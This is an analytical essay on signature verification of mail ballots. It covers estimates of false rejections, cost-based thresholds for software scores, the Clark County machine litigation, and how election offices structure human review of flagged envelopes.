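Cures give evidence about individual flags without assuming a base rate. Fortune (2024) reported that Grace Min, a voter in Maui, Hawaii, received a letter in 2024 saying that her ballot signature did not match. She emailed an affidavit confirming that the ballot was hers. If she told the truth, the flag was wrong.

Suppose a county flags 1,000 ballots for a mismatch and 550 voters confirm that they signed. It is unknown whether the other 450 signatures were genuine, so the share of wrong flags could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

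A county could narrow that range if it knew how often genuine voters respond to a notice. If 80% of wrongly flagged voters confirm their signatures, 550 confirmations mean about 690 wrong flags. If only 60% do, they mean about 920. Someone would have to measure the response rate, for instance by contacting a random sample of the voters who did not reply.

States' published cure rates are often unsuitable for this calculation. When a voter cures a missing signature, for example, the flag was correct. Washington's cure rate for challenged ballots and the national rate of 54.3% both include problems other than mismatches, so neither is a lower bound on wrong mismatch flags. Some states also let officials clear a flag through a second review. A flag cleared this way shows that two reviewers disagreed, but not which one was right.

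A confirmation can occasionally be false too. Washington compares the signature on the cure form with the one on the envelope, but a forger who intercepted the notice could pass this check by signing the same way twice. People in one household who had swapped envelopes without noticing could also confirm each other's. Either error would make the lower bound slightly too high. Forged confirmations are probably uncommon, because the forger would have to obtain the voter's mail a second time and sign another false declaration.

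Genuine voters fail to cure for many ordinary reasons. George Mangeni, a plaintiff in the Ohio case, said he never received a notice about his 2020 primary ballot, and he learned of the rejection only when the League told him what public records showed. Others are away, miss the deadline or decide a form isn't worth the trouble. A forger probably wouldn't respond either, so a failure to cure doesn't show whether the signature was genuine.

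Most Ohio counties did not record what happened after they rejected an application for a mail ballot, and the incomplete records have been read in opposite ways. Street found 10,038 applications that counties had rejected for "signature issues" over three federal elections, and could confirm that 2,581 of those applicants, or 26%, later resolved the problem. The League presented the low share as a sign of widespread disenfranchisement. The court pointed to an Associated Press report in which the few counties that tracked rejected applications said voters had largely fixed the problems by election day. Neither reading can be checked against the data. Where the records separated missing signatures from mismatched ones, 55% of the rejected applications had no signature.

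Ohio's lawyers wrote that the other individual plaintiff, Carolyn Campbell, had a signature on her application that did not match the one on her registration, and that she solved the problem by supplying an updated signature. Officials may have been right that the two signatures looked different, but she was still the person who had signed. A reviewer can therefore be right that two signatures differ and still reject a valid ballot.

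The same lower-bound logic applies outside signature checks. In *Measuring Mistakes*, Sweeney and Visnaw studied 158,857 voter registrations that Ohio scheduled for removal in 2024. They found that at least 1% of those voters faced wrongful removal and had to act to stay registered. A count of corrections misses anyone who never noticed the removal, so the true error rate could be higher.

### The unobserved base rate

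The weak point in any Bayes estimate is the assumed share of ballots that are really invalid. No one observes the true share, because officials don't know who actually signed. The available clues are each likely to miss some invalid ballots.

Detected fraud gives the lowest figure. Herndon cites one case for every 1.7 million ballots, and at that rate almost every rejection would be wrong at any plausible error rate. But that figure misses undetected forgeries and envelopes that the wrong person signed in a household mix-up.

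Wilding (2021), in *Mail Ballot Signature Rejections*, describes watching a Florida canvassing board in 2020. Officials said that husbands and wives quite commonly signed each other's envelopes, and that officials could usually resolve the problem if both envelopes came back. Wilding reasoned that if these swaps caused mismatches, mismatches should be more common at addresses with more voters. He matched the addresses on ballots from Florida's 2020 general election with the voter file to count the voters in each household.

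The probability of a mismatch increased with household size. Wilding estimates that mix-ups added about one mismatched signature per 100,000 ballots overall, which is small but about 17 times the rate of detected fraud. The evidence is indirect, since large households may differ from small ones in other ways that affect signatures. The estimate also misses any swap that reviewers accepted. Wilding suggests printing the voter's name under the signature line to prevent mix-ups.

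A rejection can be correct under the definitions used here and still discard the vote of an eligible person who filled out a ballot in good faith. This happens, for example, when a wife signs her husband's envelope by accident and a reviewer finds a mismatch. The share of rejections that stop fraud must therefore be smaller than the share that are correct.

The number of rejections sets a rough ceiling on the base rate of invalid ballots, because a check cannot rightly reject more ballots than it rejects in total. If 1 in 1,000 of the ballots Ohio received in 2016 had been invalid, there would have been about 1,200 invalid ballots. The 335 rejections could have caught at most 28% of them, so most invalid signatures would have passed. If the check caught 90% of invalid ballots, no more than about 3 ballots in 10,000 were invalid.

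Election offices nationwide rejected roughly 238,000 ballots over signatures in 2024. For even half of those rejections to be right, someone other than the voter would have had to sign about 119,000 of the envelopes. Detected fraud would account for about 28 ballots at the rate Herndon cites, and household mix-ups for about 480 at Wilding's rate. If 97% of the rejections were wrong, as estimated, some 7,000 were still right, about 14 times as many as detected fraud and mix-ups together would explain.

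This comparison makes it likely that most signature rejections are wrong, but it doesn't show how large the majority is. If a forger's ballot fails the check and nobody responds to the notice, the office may record a mismatch and close the case. Counts of prosecutions would then miss the forged ballots that the check stopped. The evidence is consistent with both 80% and 97%, so a single percentage without a range would be too precise.

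### The deterrence objection

Supporters of signature checks reply that forgery is rare because the checks discourage it. Ohio's Secretary of State conceded in the 2020 case that absentee-ballot fraud was uncommon there, but argued that a state does not have to wait for it to become widespread before acting.

The share of current rejections that are wrong depends on how many invalid ballots people send in while the check is in force, so deterrence raises that share. If the check deters nine forgers out of ten, there are fewer forgeries to reject among the genuine ballots, and a larger share of the rejections are mistakes. A very effective deterrent would have a very high proportion of wrong rejections.

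The objection matters when a state considers abolishing the check, because the base rate might then rise. States that don't compare signatures offer some evidence on whether it would. Movement Advancement Project's *Mail Ballot Verification* counts 11 states that match neither signatures nor other identifying information, such as driver's licence numbers. According to The Spokesman-Review, a political scientist testified in the Washington lawsuit that states without signature verification still have few prosecutions for voter fraud.

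That comparison weakens the case for deterrence but doesn't refute it. A state that never compares signatures has fewer chances to discover a forgery, so it might prosecute few people even if fraud were more common. States that don't compare signatures also still have other deterrents. All Voting is Local's *Signed, Sealed, Delivered—Then Discarded* notes that signing the envelope is itself a declaration under penalty of law that the ballot is the voter's own. The evidence therefore doesn't show how much additional fraud comparing signatures prevents. It also gives no reason to think that strict comparison deters more forgers than lenient comparison, since someone planning a forgery is unlikely to know how closely the county will look.

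## Choosing a threshold when wrong rejections cost more

Changing a threshold to reduce false rejections increases false acceptances, so someone has to decide how many false acceptances are as bad as one false rejection. Simple algebra then converts that number into a threshold.

### The cost rule

Let *p* be the probability that a case is invalid, *R* the cost of a false rejection and *A* the cost of a false acceptance. If an office rejects the case, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*R*. If it accepts the case, the expected cost is *pA*. Rejection does less harm on average only when (1 − *p*)*R* is smaller than *pA*, which rearranges to:

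*p* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *A*)

Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) derives a general form of this rule in which correct decisions can also have costs. In that form, *R* is how much worse it is to reject a valid case than to accept it, and *A* is how much worse it is to accept an invalid case than to reject it.

| Cost of a false rejection compared with a false acceptance | Reject only if the probability of invalidity exceeds |
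|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 |
| 2 times | 0.67 |
| 4 times | 0.80 |
| 10 times | 0.91 |
| 100 times | 0.99 |

If rejecting a valid ballot does ten times as much harm as counting an invalid one, an office should count a ballot that is 80% likely to be invalid. Out of ten such ballots, about eight would be invalid and two valid, so counting them all would do 8 units of harm and rejecting them all would do 20. In Elkan's opposite example from banking, a card company may sensibly refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost it the whole sum.

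The threshold depends on how harmful a wrong rejection is relative to a counted forgery, not on the absolute harm of either, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a vote. An office does have to decide how many counted forgeries it would tolerate to avoid losing one valid vote, and no experiment can supply that number. Every threshold implies such a number, even if the office never discusses it.

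Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. In a well-known loan dataset, the cost table assigns a cost of 1 to turning away a good customer and 0 to turning away a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. An election office would make a similar mistake, and unintentionally double *R*, if it counted the same vote both as a cost of false rejection and as a benefit of correct acceptance.

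### Scores have to become probabilities first

The rule needs a probability, but signature-matching software produces a score. Many classifiers use a default cutoff of 0.5, which is most likely not the best one for the task, according to *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. Even a score that looks like a probability may be wrong for the population an office applies it to.

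The base rate causes the largest distortion. Suppose a vendor calibrates its software on signatures of which half are forged, and the software gives an envelope a 95% probability of forgery, or odds of 19 to 1. If only 1 ballot in 1,000 is invalid, the office must multiply those odds by 1/999, which gives a probability of about 1.9%. Elkan proves the general formula for this correction.

If 1 in 1,000 ballots is invalid, the handwriting on an envelope would have to be about 10,000 times as common among invalid ballots as among valid ones to reach the 0.91 probability needed for rejection. At SigDiffuser's equal error rate on English signatures, about 7%, a failing result was only about 13 times as common among forgeries as among genuine signatures. A signature far below the threshold is stronger evidence than one just under it, but 13 is far short of 10,000. A handwriting comparison will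 therefore seldom justify a rejection by itself if losing a valid vote is ten times as bad as counting a forgery.

Elkan's correction assumes that only the base rate has changed. That is doubtful for ballots, because benchmark forgers practise, unlike a husband who signs his wife's envelope by mistake. Elkan also describes finding the threshold by experiment, for classifiers that rank cases roughly correctly but give unreliable probabilities. *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of lecture slides from LMU Munich, explains the procedure, which is to try many thresholds on data that the model did not train on, add up the cost of the errors at each, and choose the threshold with the lowest total cost. In its example, which uses loan applicants, the formula gives a threshold of 0.75, but the best threshold in practice for one common type of model is substantially different.

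A county would need envelopes it already knows to be valid or invalid. It can collect valid ones from voters who have confirmed their signatures. For invalid ones, it could compare one voter's envelope with another voter's file, which resembles a household mix-up but is a poor test for skilled forgery. The test sample will contain a much larger share of invalid envelopes than a real election, so the county has to weight the errors by the real share before adding up the harm they cause. Nobody knows that share, so the county should repeat the calculation with several plausible values.

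### Deferring a case

An office can also decline to decide a case on the score alone. The classic treatment of this option is C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which withholds a decision whenever the probability of the most likely answer is below a set threshold. Chow calls withholding a decision "reject", which is different from rejecting a person's case.

When the costs are unequal, the same reasoning gives two thresholds. Let *D* be the cost of sending a case to a human reviewer, including staff time and the harm from the reviewer's mistakes. The software should accept the case if *p* is below *D* ÷ *A*, reject it if *p* is above 1 − *D* ÷ *R*, and send everything in between to the reviewer.

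Suppose a false acceptance costs 1, a false rejection 10 and a review 0.02. The software should then accept a ballot if the probability that it is invalid is below 2% and reject it only if that probability is above 99.8%. It could therefore reject a group of ballots without human review only if fewer than 1 in 500 of them were valid. Raising *R* moves the upper threshold closer to 100%, but changes the lower one only if reviewers' mistakes make *D* larger. This is the main theoretical argument for letting software accept ballots but not reject them.

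### What cure changes

If a share *k* of wrongly flagged voters cure their ballots, and the notice and the voter's effort together cost *c*, the expected cost of flagging a valid ballot falls from *R* to (1 − *k*)*R* + *c*, which replaces *R* in the cost rule. This assumes that no forger cures and ignores the small cost of sending a notice about an invalid ballot.

If *R* is ten times *A* and *c* is ignored, the threshold falls from 0.91 with no cure to 0.80 if 60% of wrongly flagged voters cure, and to 0.50 if 90% do. If all of them cure, the threshold falls to zero without *c*, but only to 0.33 if *c*, the burden of the notice and the effort, is half of *A*.

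Some states have given voters no chance to cure a signature defect. *Behind the Scenes of Mail Voting* (Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project, 2021) lists Texas, Arkansas, South Dakota and Tennessee among them, and reports that Mississippi compared signatures in the 2020 general election and discarded mismatched ballots without telling the voter first. In these states *k* was zero, so the full *R* applied to every wrong flag.

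Overestimating *k* makes aggressive flagging look less harmful than it is. Suppose a county has 100 ballots that are each 60% likely to be invalid. If it expects 90% of genuine voters to cure, it predicts that flagging them all will stop 60 invalid ballots and lose 4 valid ones. If losing a valid vote is ten times as bad as counting an invalid one, those 4 losses are as bad as counting 40 invalid ballots, so flagging seems worthwhile. But if only 60% cure, the county loses 16 valid votes, which is as bad as counting 160 invalid ballots, and flagging does more harm than good.

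A county could easily make this mistake by borrowing a cure rate from elsewhere. Rates from a presidential election, when campaigns contact flagged voters, may not apply to a quiet local one. *The rise of mail-in voting comes with a price*, an Associated Press report (McAvoy and Alexander, 2024), describes Joshua Kamalo, a truck driver on Maui who had to get through traffic and find parking to sign an affidavit at the county office. He said he probably would not have bothered if a council race had been less close. The rate may also fall as the number of flagged ballots rises, because the same staff have more voters to reach.

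An average cure rate can also hide differences between groups. Suppose a county wrongly flags 1,000 voters in each of two groups, and 80% of the first group cure but only 40% of the second. The average is 60%, but the first group loses 200 votes and the second loses 600. A threshold based on the average is too aggressive for the second group. InvestigateWest's *Latino voters have higher than average ballot signature rejection rates in Washington* reports that Washington counties challenged Latino voters' ballots more often and that those voters cured at lower rates.

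### Three settings compared

Return to the state with 1,000,000 mail ballots, of which 1,000 are invalid. Assume that 60% of wrongly flagged voters cure and no forger does. The state can choose among three settings for the check as a whole, including any human review:

- The lenient setting flags 0.2% of valid ballots and 50% of invalid ones.
- The middle setting flags 1% of valid ballots and 80% of invalid ones.
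- The strict setting flags 5% of valid ballots and 95% of invalid ones.

| Setting | Valid ballots flagged | Voters who cure | Valid votes lost | Invalid ballots stopped | Invalid ballots counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1,998 | 1,199 | 799 | 500 | 500 |
| Middle | 9,990 | 5,994 | 3,996 | 800 | 200 |
| Strict | 49,950 | 29,970 | 19,980 | 950 | 50 |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting loses about 3,200 more valid votes and stops 300 more invalid ones. Moving from the middle to the strict setting loses about 16,000 more valid votes and stops another 150 invalid ones. The first move makes sense only if counting one invalid vote does more harm than losing about 11 valid ones, and the second only if it does more harm than losing about 107.

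The comparison should cover each move to a stricter setting as well as the totals. Over the whole election, the strict setting loses about 21 valid votes for each invalid ballot it stops. That average includes the easy cases that the lenient setting would have caught anyway, so it makes the last move look much better than it is.

The lenient setting loses 799 valid votes to stop 500 invalid ones, so flagging no ballots would do less harm even if the state weighed the two errors equally. Only about 20% of the ballots flagged at this setting are invalid, but the cost rule requires the probability that a ballot is invalid to be above 29% if the errors are weighed equally, and above 80% if a wrong rejection counts ten times as much as a wrong acceptance. Some of the most suspicious ballots may individually exceed the required probability, so the state might do better with a setting more lenient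 than any of the three.

The example leaves out the check's effect in deterring forgers. Including it would favour the strict setting only if that setting deterred many more forgers than the middle one.

The results are sensitive to both assumptions. If only 30% of wrongly flagged voters cure, the first move loses about 5,600 valid votes instead of 3,200, and the second about 28,000. If only 100 of the million ballots are invalid, the first move still loses about 3,200 valid votes but stops just 30 invalid ones.

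### Three designs

How much damage a badly chosen threshold does depends on what the software may do with a low score.

| Design | What happens after a low score | Errors possible without human agreement | Main cost of a stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only | Staff check the envelope as if there were no software | False acceptance | Staff time |
| Accept and defer | Staff receive the envelope as a doubtful match | False acceptance | Staff time, plus any influence on the reviewer |
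| May reject | The software refuses the signature | Both | Lost votes |

The first two designs use the same threshold but differ in what the reviewer knows. In an accept-only system, the reviewer starts afresh without seeing the score, whereas in a deferral system the referral itself suggests that something is wrong. San Bernardino County, California, refers a ballot to trained staff if its software does not find enough similarity. The Center for Civic Design's *Voting by mail and the impact of signatures for voters with disabilities* recommends a similar arrangement, in which software does the first review and a bipartisan team reviews the mismatches it flags.

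Under either design, a stricter software setting sends more genuine envelopes to reviewers, who wrongly flag some of them. Suppose 100,000 genuine envelopes arrive, and reviewers wrongly flag 1% of those they examine. If the software accepts 30% of the envelopes, reviewers see 70,000 and wrongly flag 700. If it accepts 20%, they see 80,000 and wrongly flag 800. The real difference is probably smaller, because people would also accept most of the signatures that software accepts. But a county that tightens its software to prevent fraud should still expect a few more genuine voters to receive a notice.

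Software that is allowed to reject signatures needs the second, much higher threshold from the deferral rule. If a county uses a single threshold, the software rejects every signature that is not an obvious match. The Stanford study found a jump in rejections in California counties without human review, as one would expect from that design.

### Clark County's setting of 40

Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, has the best-documented threshold in the country because the losing side in the 2020 presidential election challenged it in court several times. The fullest account is in the findings of a state trial judge, James Todd Russell, which the Nevada Supreme Court upheld and attached to its decision in *Law v. Whitmer* (2020).

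The county acquired its Agilis sorting machine, which used Parascript's signature software, from Runbeck Election Services for the June 2020 primary. After testing before the primary, the county chose a setting of 40 on a scale from 1 to 100, and it kept that setting in November after further tests. The county accepted without further review any envelope that scored 40 or better and sent the others to people. The setting was a cutoff score, not the percentage of ballots the machine would accept.

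The machine accepted about 30% of signatures in November 2020. Many of the county's reference signatures were motor vehicle department images below 200 dots per inch, which the software could not read as signatures. It passed those envelopes to staff, so poor images added to the workload but did not cause false acceptances, according to the findings.

Jeff Ellington of Runbeck testified that any setting between 15 and 85 would produce substantially similar results. If so, the disputed choice between 40 and 50 made little difference. Results could be this similar if most signatures scored either very high or very low. Signatures compared with unreadable references would fail at any setting, so in that case better images would raise the acceptance rate more than a lower threshold would. However, Ellington's testimony was about how many signatures the machine accepted, and the findings include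 no false acceptance rate for any setting.

After human review, Clark County flagged 6,864 ballots for a signature mismatch, or 1.51% of those it received. Voters cured 5,506 of them, about 80%, and the county rejected the other 1,358. These figures cover only mismatches, so they avoid the main problem with most published cure rates. If the voters who cured their ballots told the truth, at least four in five of the county's flags were wrong.

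Washoe County, which did not use the machine, flagged 1.53%. The rates are nearly identical, which suggests that the machine made little difference to how strict the whole process was, although differences between the two counties' voters and staff may have offset its effect.

More recently, the machine has accepted a smaller share of envelopes. In 2024 a county spokeswoman told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that it typically accepted 20% to 25%, and that the share rises when voters update their signatures. She did not give the current threshold.

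### Kraus v. Cegavske

On October 23, 2020, Clark County voter Fred Kraus, the Trump campaign and the Nevada Republican Party sued Nevada's secretary of state, Barbara Cegavske, and the county's registrar, Joseph Gloria. PolitiFact (2020) reported that they accused Gloria of deliberately lowering the machine's "tolerance level" below the manufacturer's recommendation to reduce rejections. The county replied that there was no recommended setting and that its tests had shown a setting of 40 would accept the obvious matches.

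As evidence that signature checks were lax, the plaintiffs noted that Clark County had returned 1.45% of ballots for signature issues, compared with 3.78% in Churchill County, which did not use the machine. The comparison was weak because Churchill had the highest rate in the state, as PolitiFact pointed out, and because a higher rate can result from stricter review of genuine signatures as easily as from catching more forgeries.

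After a day-long hearing, Judge James Wilson refused all five of the plaintiffs' requests, including one to stop using the machine. The Nevada Independent's *Judge rejects Trump campaign effort to slow down* (2020) reported his findings that the plaintiffs had "failed to show any error or flaw" in the machine's results and lacked standing to sue. Gloria had testified that without the machine the county might well miss the legal deadline for processing ballots. With the machine accepting 30% of signatures, switching it off would have increased the manual work by about 40%.

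The Nevada Supreme Court declined to intervene on November 3. The plaintiffs then settled with the state and the county on terms that gave observers a better view of another part of the process but did not change the use of the machine, according to documents filed with the *Declaration of Gregory L. Zunino* (Zunino, 2020). The court dismissed the appeal at the plaintiffs' request.

A second suit followed in federal court. Jill Stokke said that when she went to vote in person, officials told her she had already cast a mail ballot, which she denied. In her complaint, *Stokke v Cegavske* (2020), she blamed the signature software. The Nevada State Democratic Party and the Democratic National Committee answered in their *Proposed Intervenor-Defendants’ Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Emergency Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2020) that Nevada law allowed electronic processing and required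 human judgement only for a rejection, when at least two employees had to question the signature. Judge Andrew Gordon refused to stop the use of the machine because the plaintiffs had not produced enough evidence, according to The Nevada Independent's *Jill Stokke*.

The rulings show only that the plaintiffs, who had the burden of proof, could not prove that the machine made errors. That does not establish that the machine is highly reliable, which is how Zunino, a lawyer for the state, described it after the Kraus hearing. Estimating the false acceptance rate at a setting of 40 would require an independent test with known forgeries, and neither judge ordered one.

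### What official guidance says about settings

Federal guidance on thresholds is limited. The Election Assistance Commission's advice to accept only nearly perfect matches, which VentureBeat reported in 2020, suits software that may only accept a signature or defer it to staff, because a strict setting mostly gives staff more signatures to review. In software that may reject, the same setting would reject many genuine signatures, which are often far from a perfect match. Guidance on thresholds is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies whether the software may reject.

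The Florida Division of Elections' *Signature Matching Training and Verification*, a rule text with no adoption date, calls for software "calibrated for a match that is based on minimal variance" between the two signatures. "Calibrated" here means set strictly, not adjusted to turn scores into probabilities. The text also gives the canvassing board final authority and forbids replacing the board with software. It does not define "minimal variance", so two counties could follow it with quite different thresholds.

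Nevada regulates the testing of signature-verification devices instead of their threshold. A 2021 law, Nevada Statutes' *County clerk to test accuracy of electronic devices used to verify signatures* (2024), requires a clerk to test the device before each election to ensure that it uses the same standards as a person would. People from more than one party must also review at least 1% of the signatures the device verifies each day. A human standard is a sensible minimum for acceptances, but it does not by itself determine how much weight to give wrong rejections relative to wrong acceptances, because the people may be too strict or too lenient to begin with.

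### The case for stricter settings and the case for looser ones

People who want stricter settings point first to the number of blank ballots that go astray when a state mails one to every active voter. In *County lowers ‘confidence level’ for ballot signatures*, the Las Vegas columnist Victor Joecks described readers who had received ballots for relatives who had died or moved away. He objected that officials can adjust how strict signature verification is. A Runbeck executive told him that the company recommends bipartisan agreement before a county changes the required score, and Joecks wrote that Clark County had not obtained it. His point about agreement is a good one whether a county raises or lowers the threshold, because choosing a threshold is a judgement about values as much as a technical one.

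Joecks also ran a test in the 2020 election. He wrote out nine people's names in his own handwriting, and they copied his versions onto their ballot envelopes. The county accepted eight of the nine, according to the Washington Examiner's *Eight of nine mismatched signatures accepted in Nevada mail-in ballot experiment*. Joecks reported in *Clark County accepted my signature on 6 mail ballot envelopes* that the county accepted six more envelopes in 2022.

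The test suggests that the check can miss signatures that look little like the ones on file. It is too small to give an error rate, and it doesn't show whether the machine or a person accepted the envelopes. Since people reviewed about 70% of signatures that year, a stricter machine setting might have made no difference. The volunteers signed their own envelopes, so all nine ballots were valid under the definitions used here, and a stricter check would have produced more false rejections. Joecks noted that even perfect verification would not stop someone who can copy a relative's signature.

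Those who want looser thresholds point to the ballots that officials already reject. McAvoy and Alexander report that Nevada counties rejected about 9,000 mail ballots in November 2024, mainly for signature problems, and that more than half were in Clark County. Nine votes decided the North Las Vegas City Council race. Sondra Cosgrove, a historian who runs the civic group Vote Nevada, called the problem "a crisis level that needs to get fixed". The total includes ballots with missing signatures, which would be rejected at any threshold.

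Lowering the software's score threshold would also help genuine voters less than its supporters may hope. In Nevada, people make every rejection, so the standard they apply affects lost votes more directly than the machine's score does. A lower threshold helps genuine voters only by keeping some of their envelopes away from reviewers who would have wrongly flagged them. It also lets through any forgery that scores in the same range, and neither side has published a count of such forgeries.

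Some proposals add evidence instead of moving the threshold. Georgia dropped its signature comparison and now asks mail voters for a driver's licence or state identity card number. In 2024, 73% of Nevada voters approved a constitutional amendment that would require a licence or Social Security number as well as the signature, subject to a second vote in 2026. A state could use a matching number to accept a ballot from a voter whose handwriting has changed, which would reduce false rejections without loosening the signature standard. But if the state requires both to match, it can reject a valid ballot over a problem with either one.

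## Organising human review of flagged cases

Where software may accept signatures but not reject them, people make every rejection. An election office has to decide who those people are, what they see, how long they spend on each envelope, what they must presume, how many of them must agree to reject, and who makes the final decision.

### Who reviews

Staffing depends mostly on county size. The Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project found that some California counties use more than 70 people to check signatures, while small ones rely on one to three permanent employees. Staffing varied similarly in Florida in 2020. Miami-Dade County hired 30 to 100 temporary workers, mostly the same people each year, and each had to pass a test set by a forensic document laboratory. In Wakulla County, which has about 34,000 residents, one woman had checked almost every signature for ten years without formal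 training. In 2018, neither Florida nor Georgia required special training for the officials who judged signatures, according to Mother Jones' *Signature Experts Are Aghast at How Red States Vet Mail-In Ballots* (2018).

Years on the job are a doubtful substitute for training. Reviewers learn from experience only when they find out which of their decisions were wrong. In most offices, their only regular source of that information is cure forms, which don't identify the forgeries they accepted.

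Some states also consider the reviewers' party, as Colorado does with its two-judge teams. In February 2026, a Colorado House committee heard testimony on a further bill about signature review. One supporter, Ingrid Moore, argued that bipartisan teams already interpret ballots that the counting machines cannot read, so using them for signatures would be a small change, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Typed Text of Testimony Submitted* (2026). A mixed team guards against favouritism but does less to prevent honest mistakes, since a Democrat and a Republican looking at the same blurry scan will often be misled in the same way.

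### What reviewers see

A reviewer needs only the signature on the envelope and the signatures on file, but most systems display more. *Bureaucratic Bias or Voter Side Factors* notes that in Washington the voter's printed name appears on the ballot declaration and in the state's election software. A name often suggests a person's ethnicity and sex. In an experiment for the same article, evaluators rejected genuine signatures more often when they were paired with Hispanic names than with White ones.

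The regulations in the California Secretary of State's *Petition Processing, Signature Verification, Ballot Processing, and Ballot Counting* direct officials to try to hide identifying information at the first review, and forbid them to consider party preference, race or ethnicity. *Recommendations for reducing mail ballot rejection rates*, by the behavioural design group ideas42, similarly advises hiding the voter's neighbourhood, race and age from the first reviewer. The voter's name cannot always be hidden, because many people sign legibly.

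The same California regulations, however, let officials consider a voter's age, possible disability and primary language, any of which may explain an odd signature. An office can follow both provisions by showing the first reviewer only the handwriting and giving these details to whoever later considers a rejection. That person can use them to excuse a difference, but the office should not accept them as a reason for suspicion.

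The number of reference signatures also matters, but its effect depends on the rule for using them. In California a signature passes if it resembles any one signature on file, so each additional reference gives a genuine voter another chance to match. If a signature had to match every reference, more references would mean more rejections.

### Time and presumptions

*Bureaucratic Bias or Voter Side Factors* cites reports that election workers in many states may have as little as five seconds for each signature. That pace is less alarming for acceptances than for rejections. Suppose a county receives 100,000 envelopes. Checking each for five seconds takes about 139 hours. If 2% fail that check, and two more reviewers each spend two minutes on every failure, the further review adds about 133 hours. This roughly doubles the total labour and gives each doubtful signature 48 times as much time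 as the first check did.

A presumption gives reviewers a default when they are unsure. California's regulations presume that the signature is the voter's, do not require an exact match, and allow rejection only if officials find "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the signatures differ in multiple, significant and obvious respects. Nearly all envelopes are genuine, so this presumption is also more likely to be right than wrong.

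First-stage instructions can also encourage workers to flag signatures. Votebeat reported that Arizona's training guide acknowledges that signatures from electronic pads may be blurry or messy but tells workers not to "waste time trying to 'explain away' the differences." Workers who struggle to explain a difference are supposed to flag it for a second check. This is defensible if the second reviewer starts afresh with more reference signatures and more time, but harmful if that reviewer treats the flag as a finding that the signatures don't match.

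A presumption also needs a secure legal basis. Michigan's secretary of state told clerks in 2020 to presume that signatures were genuine, but a state court invalidated the guidance in March 2021 because she had not followed the formal rulemaking procedure.

### How many must agree

Suppose the office rejects a ballot only if both reviewers vote to reject it. Suppose also that each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of valid ballots and misses 20% of invalid ones, and that their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. Together they wrongly reject only 0.25% of valid ballots (5% of 5%). But because both must catch an invalid ballot for it to be rejected, they catch only 64% of invalid ballots (80% of 80%) and miss 36%.

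If the two reviewers always err on the same ballots, the pair wrongly rejects 5% of valid ballots and accepts 20% of invalid ones, just as one reviewer would.

Real pairs fall somewhere between. If *e* is the rate at which each reviewer rejects a given kind of ballot, and *r* is the correlation between their decisions on it, from 0 for independence to 1 for perfect agreement, then:

share rejected by both = *e*² + *r* × *e*(1 − *e*)

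The table applies this formula to a million ballots, of which 1,000 are invalid.

| Correlation | Valid ballots wrongly rejected | Invalid ballots missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,498 (0.25%) | 360 (36%) |
| 0.2 | 11,988 (1.2%) | 328 (33%) |
| 0.5 | 26,224 (2.6%) | 280 (28%) |
| 1 | 49,950 (5%) | 200 (20%) |

Even a modest correlation between the two reviewers' errors removes much of the benefit of using a pair. With a correlation of 0.2, the pair wrongly rejects almost five times as many valid ballots as it would if the errors were independent.

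Compared with one reviewer, two independent reviewers save about 47,500 more valid ballots from rejection and let through 160 more invalid ones, a ratio of roughly 297 to 1. If the correlation between the reviewers is 0.5, both numbers halve and the ratio stays the same. A second reviewer is therefore worth having for almost any weighting of wrongful rejections against wrongful acceptances, though the gain may be much smaller than it would be with independent reviewers.

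The agreement rule has to specify whether both reviewers must agree to accept a ballot or to reject it. If either reviewer could reject a ballot alone, two independent reviewers would wrongly reject 9.75% of valid ballots and miss only 4% of invalid ones. An office that adds a second reviewer to improve accuracy without specifying this rule could nearly double its false rejections.

California requires two officials to agree before rejecting a signature, but the wording doesn't make clear whether the person who first flagged it can be one of them. The UCLA Voting Rights Project's memo to a California Senate committee proposes three reviewers and a stated reason for each rejection. Three independent reviewers with the error rates above would wrongly reject about 125 valid ballots per million and miss 488 of the 1,000 invalid ones. Adding the third reviewer saves about 19 valid ballots for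 each additional invalid one accepted. That ratio is far lower than for the second reviewer, but still favourable if losing a valid vote is at least as bad as counting an invalid one.

### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

Reviewers will inevitably make some of the same errors, because they work from the same images and those who attended the same class tend to misread the same features.

Review procedure can also raise the false rejection rate. In most offices the second reviewer sees only envelopes that have already failed, so she knows that a colleague or a machine had doubts. Suppose she would confirm one in 20 of the first reviewer's wrong flags if she didn't know about the first decision, but confirms half when she does. The pair's false rejection rate then rises from 0.25% to 2.5%. She may be acting sensibly, because a colleague's doubt is some evidence of a mismatch. But the agreement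 rule counts the two votes as separate examinations, and hers is now partly a copy of the first. Showing both reviewers a low score has the same effect, because it pushes them towards rejecting the same envelopes.

Paperwork can also pass the first reviewer's decision on to the next. The San Bernardino County Registrar of Voters has staff attach a label recording earlier research to one type of challenged envelope, which does not involve mismatches, so that the next reviewers can avoid extra work. This saves time when the question is factual, such as whether a registration was cancelled. But when the question is a matter of judgement, such as whether handwriting matches, the second review is meant to repeat the work.

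### Do people correct an algorithm or follow it?

Experiments on other tasks suggest that people often follow automated recommendations. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened job applicants using simulated AI recommendations. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, participants chose White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. The researchers had controlled the quality of the résumés, so participants had little reason to reject the recommendation. A reviewer judging a borderline signature is in a similar position, but might find it easier to overrule a bad score when the signatures obviously match.

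In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 participants check an AI's suggestions in an annotation task, and randomly varied how much work a correction required. Participants who had to supply the correction themselves when they found an error were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured it. The finding on effort suggests that a signature check should attach the paperwork to rejection, the harmful decision. If a reviewer must write a reason to overrule the software but can confirm a mismatch with one click, tired reviewers will confirm. The UCLA proposal avoids this by requiring a reason only for a rejection.

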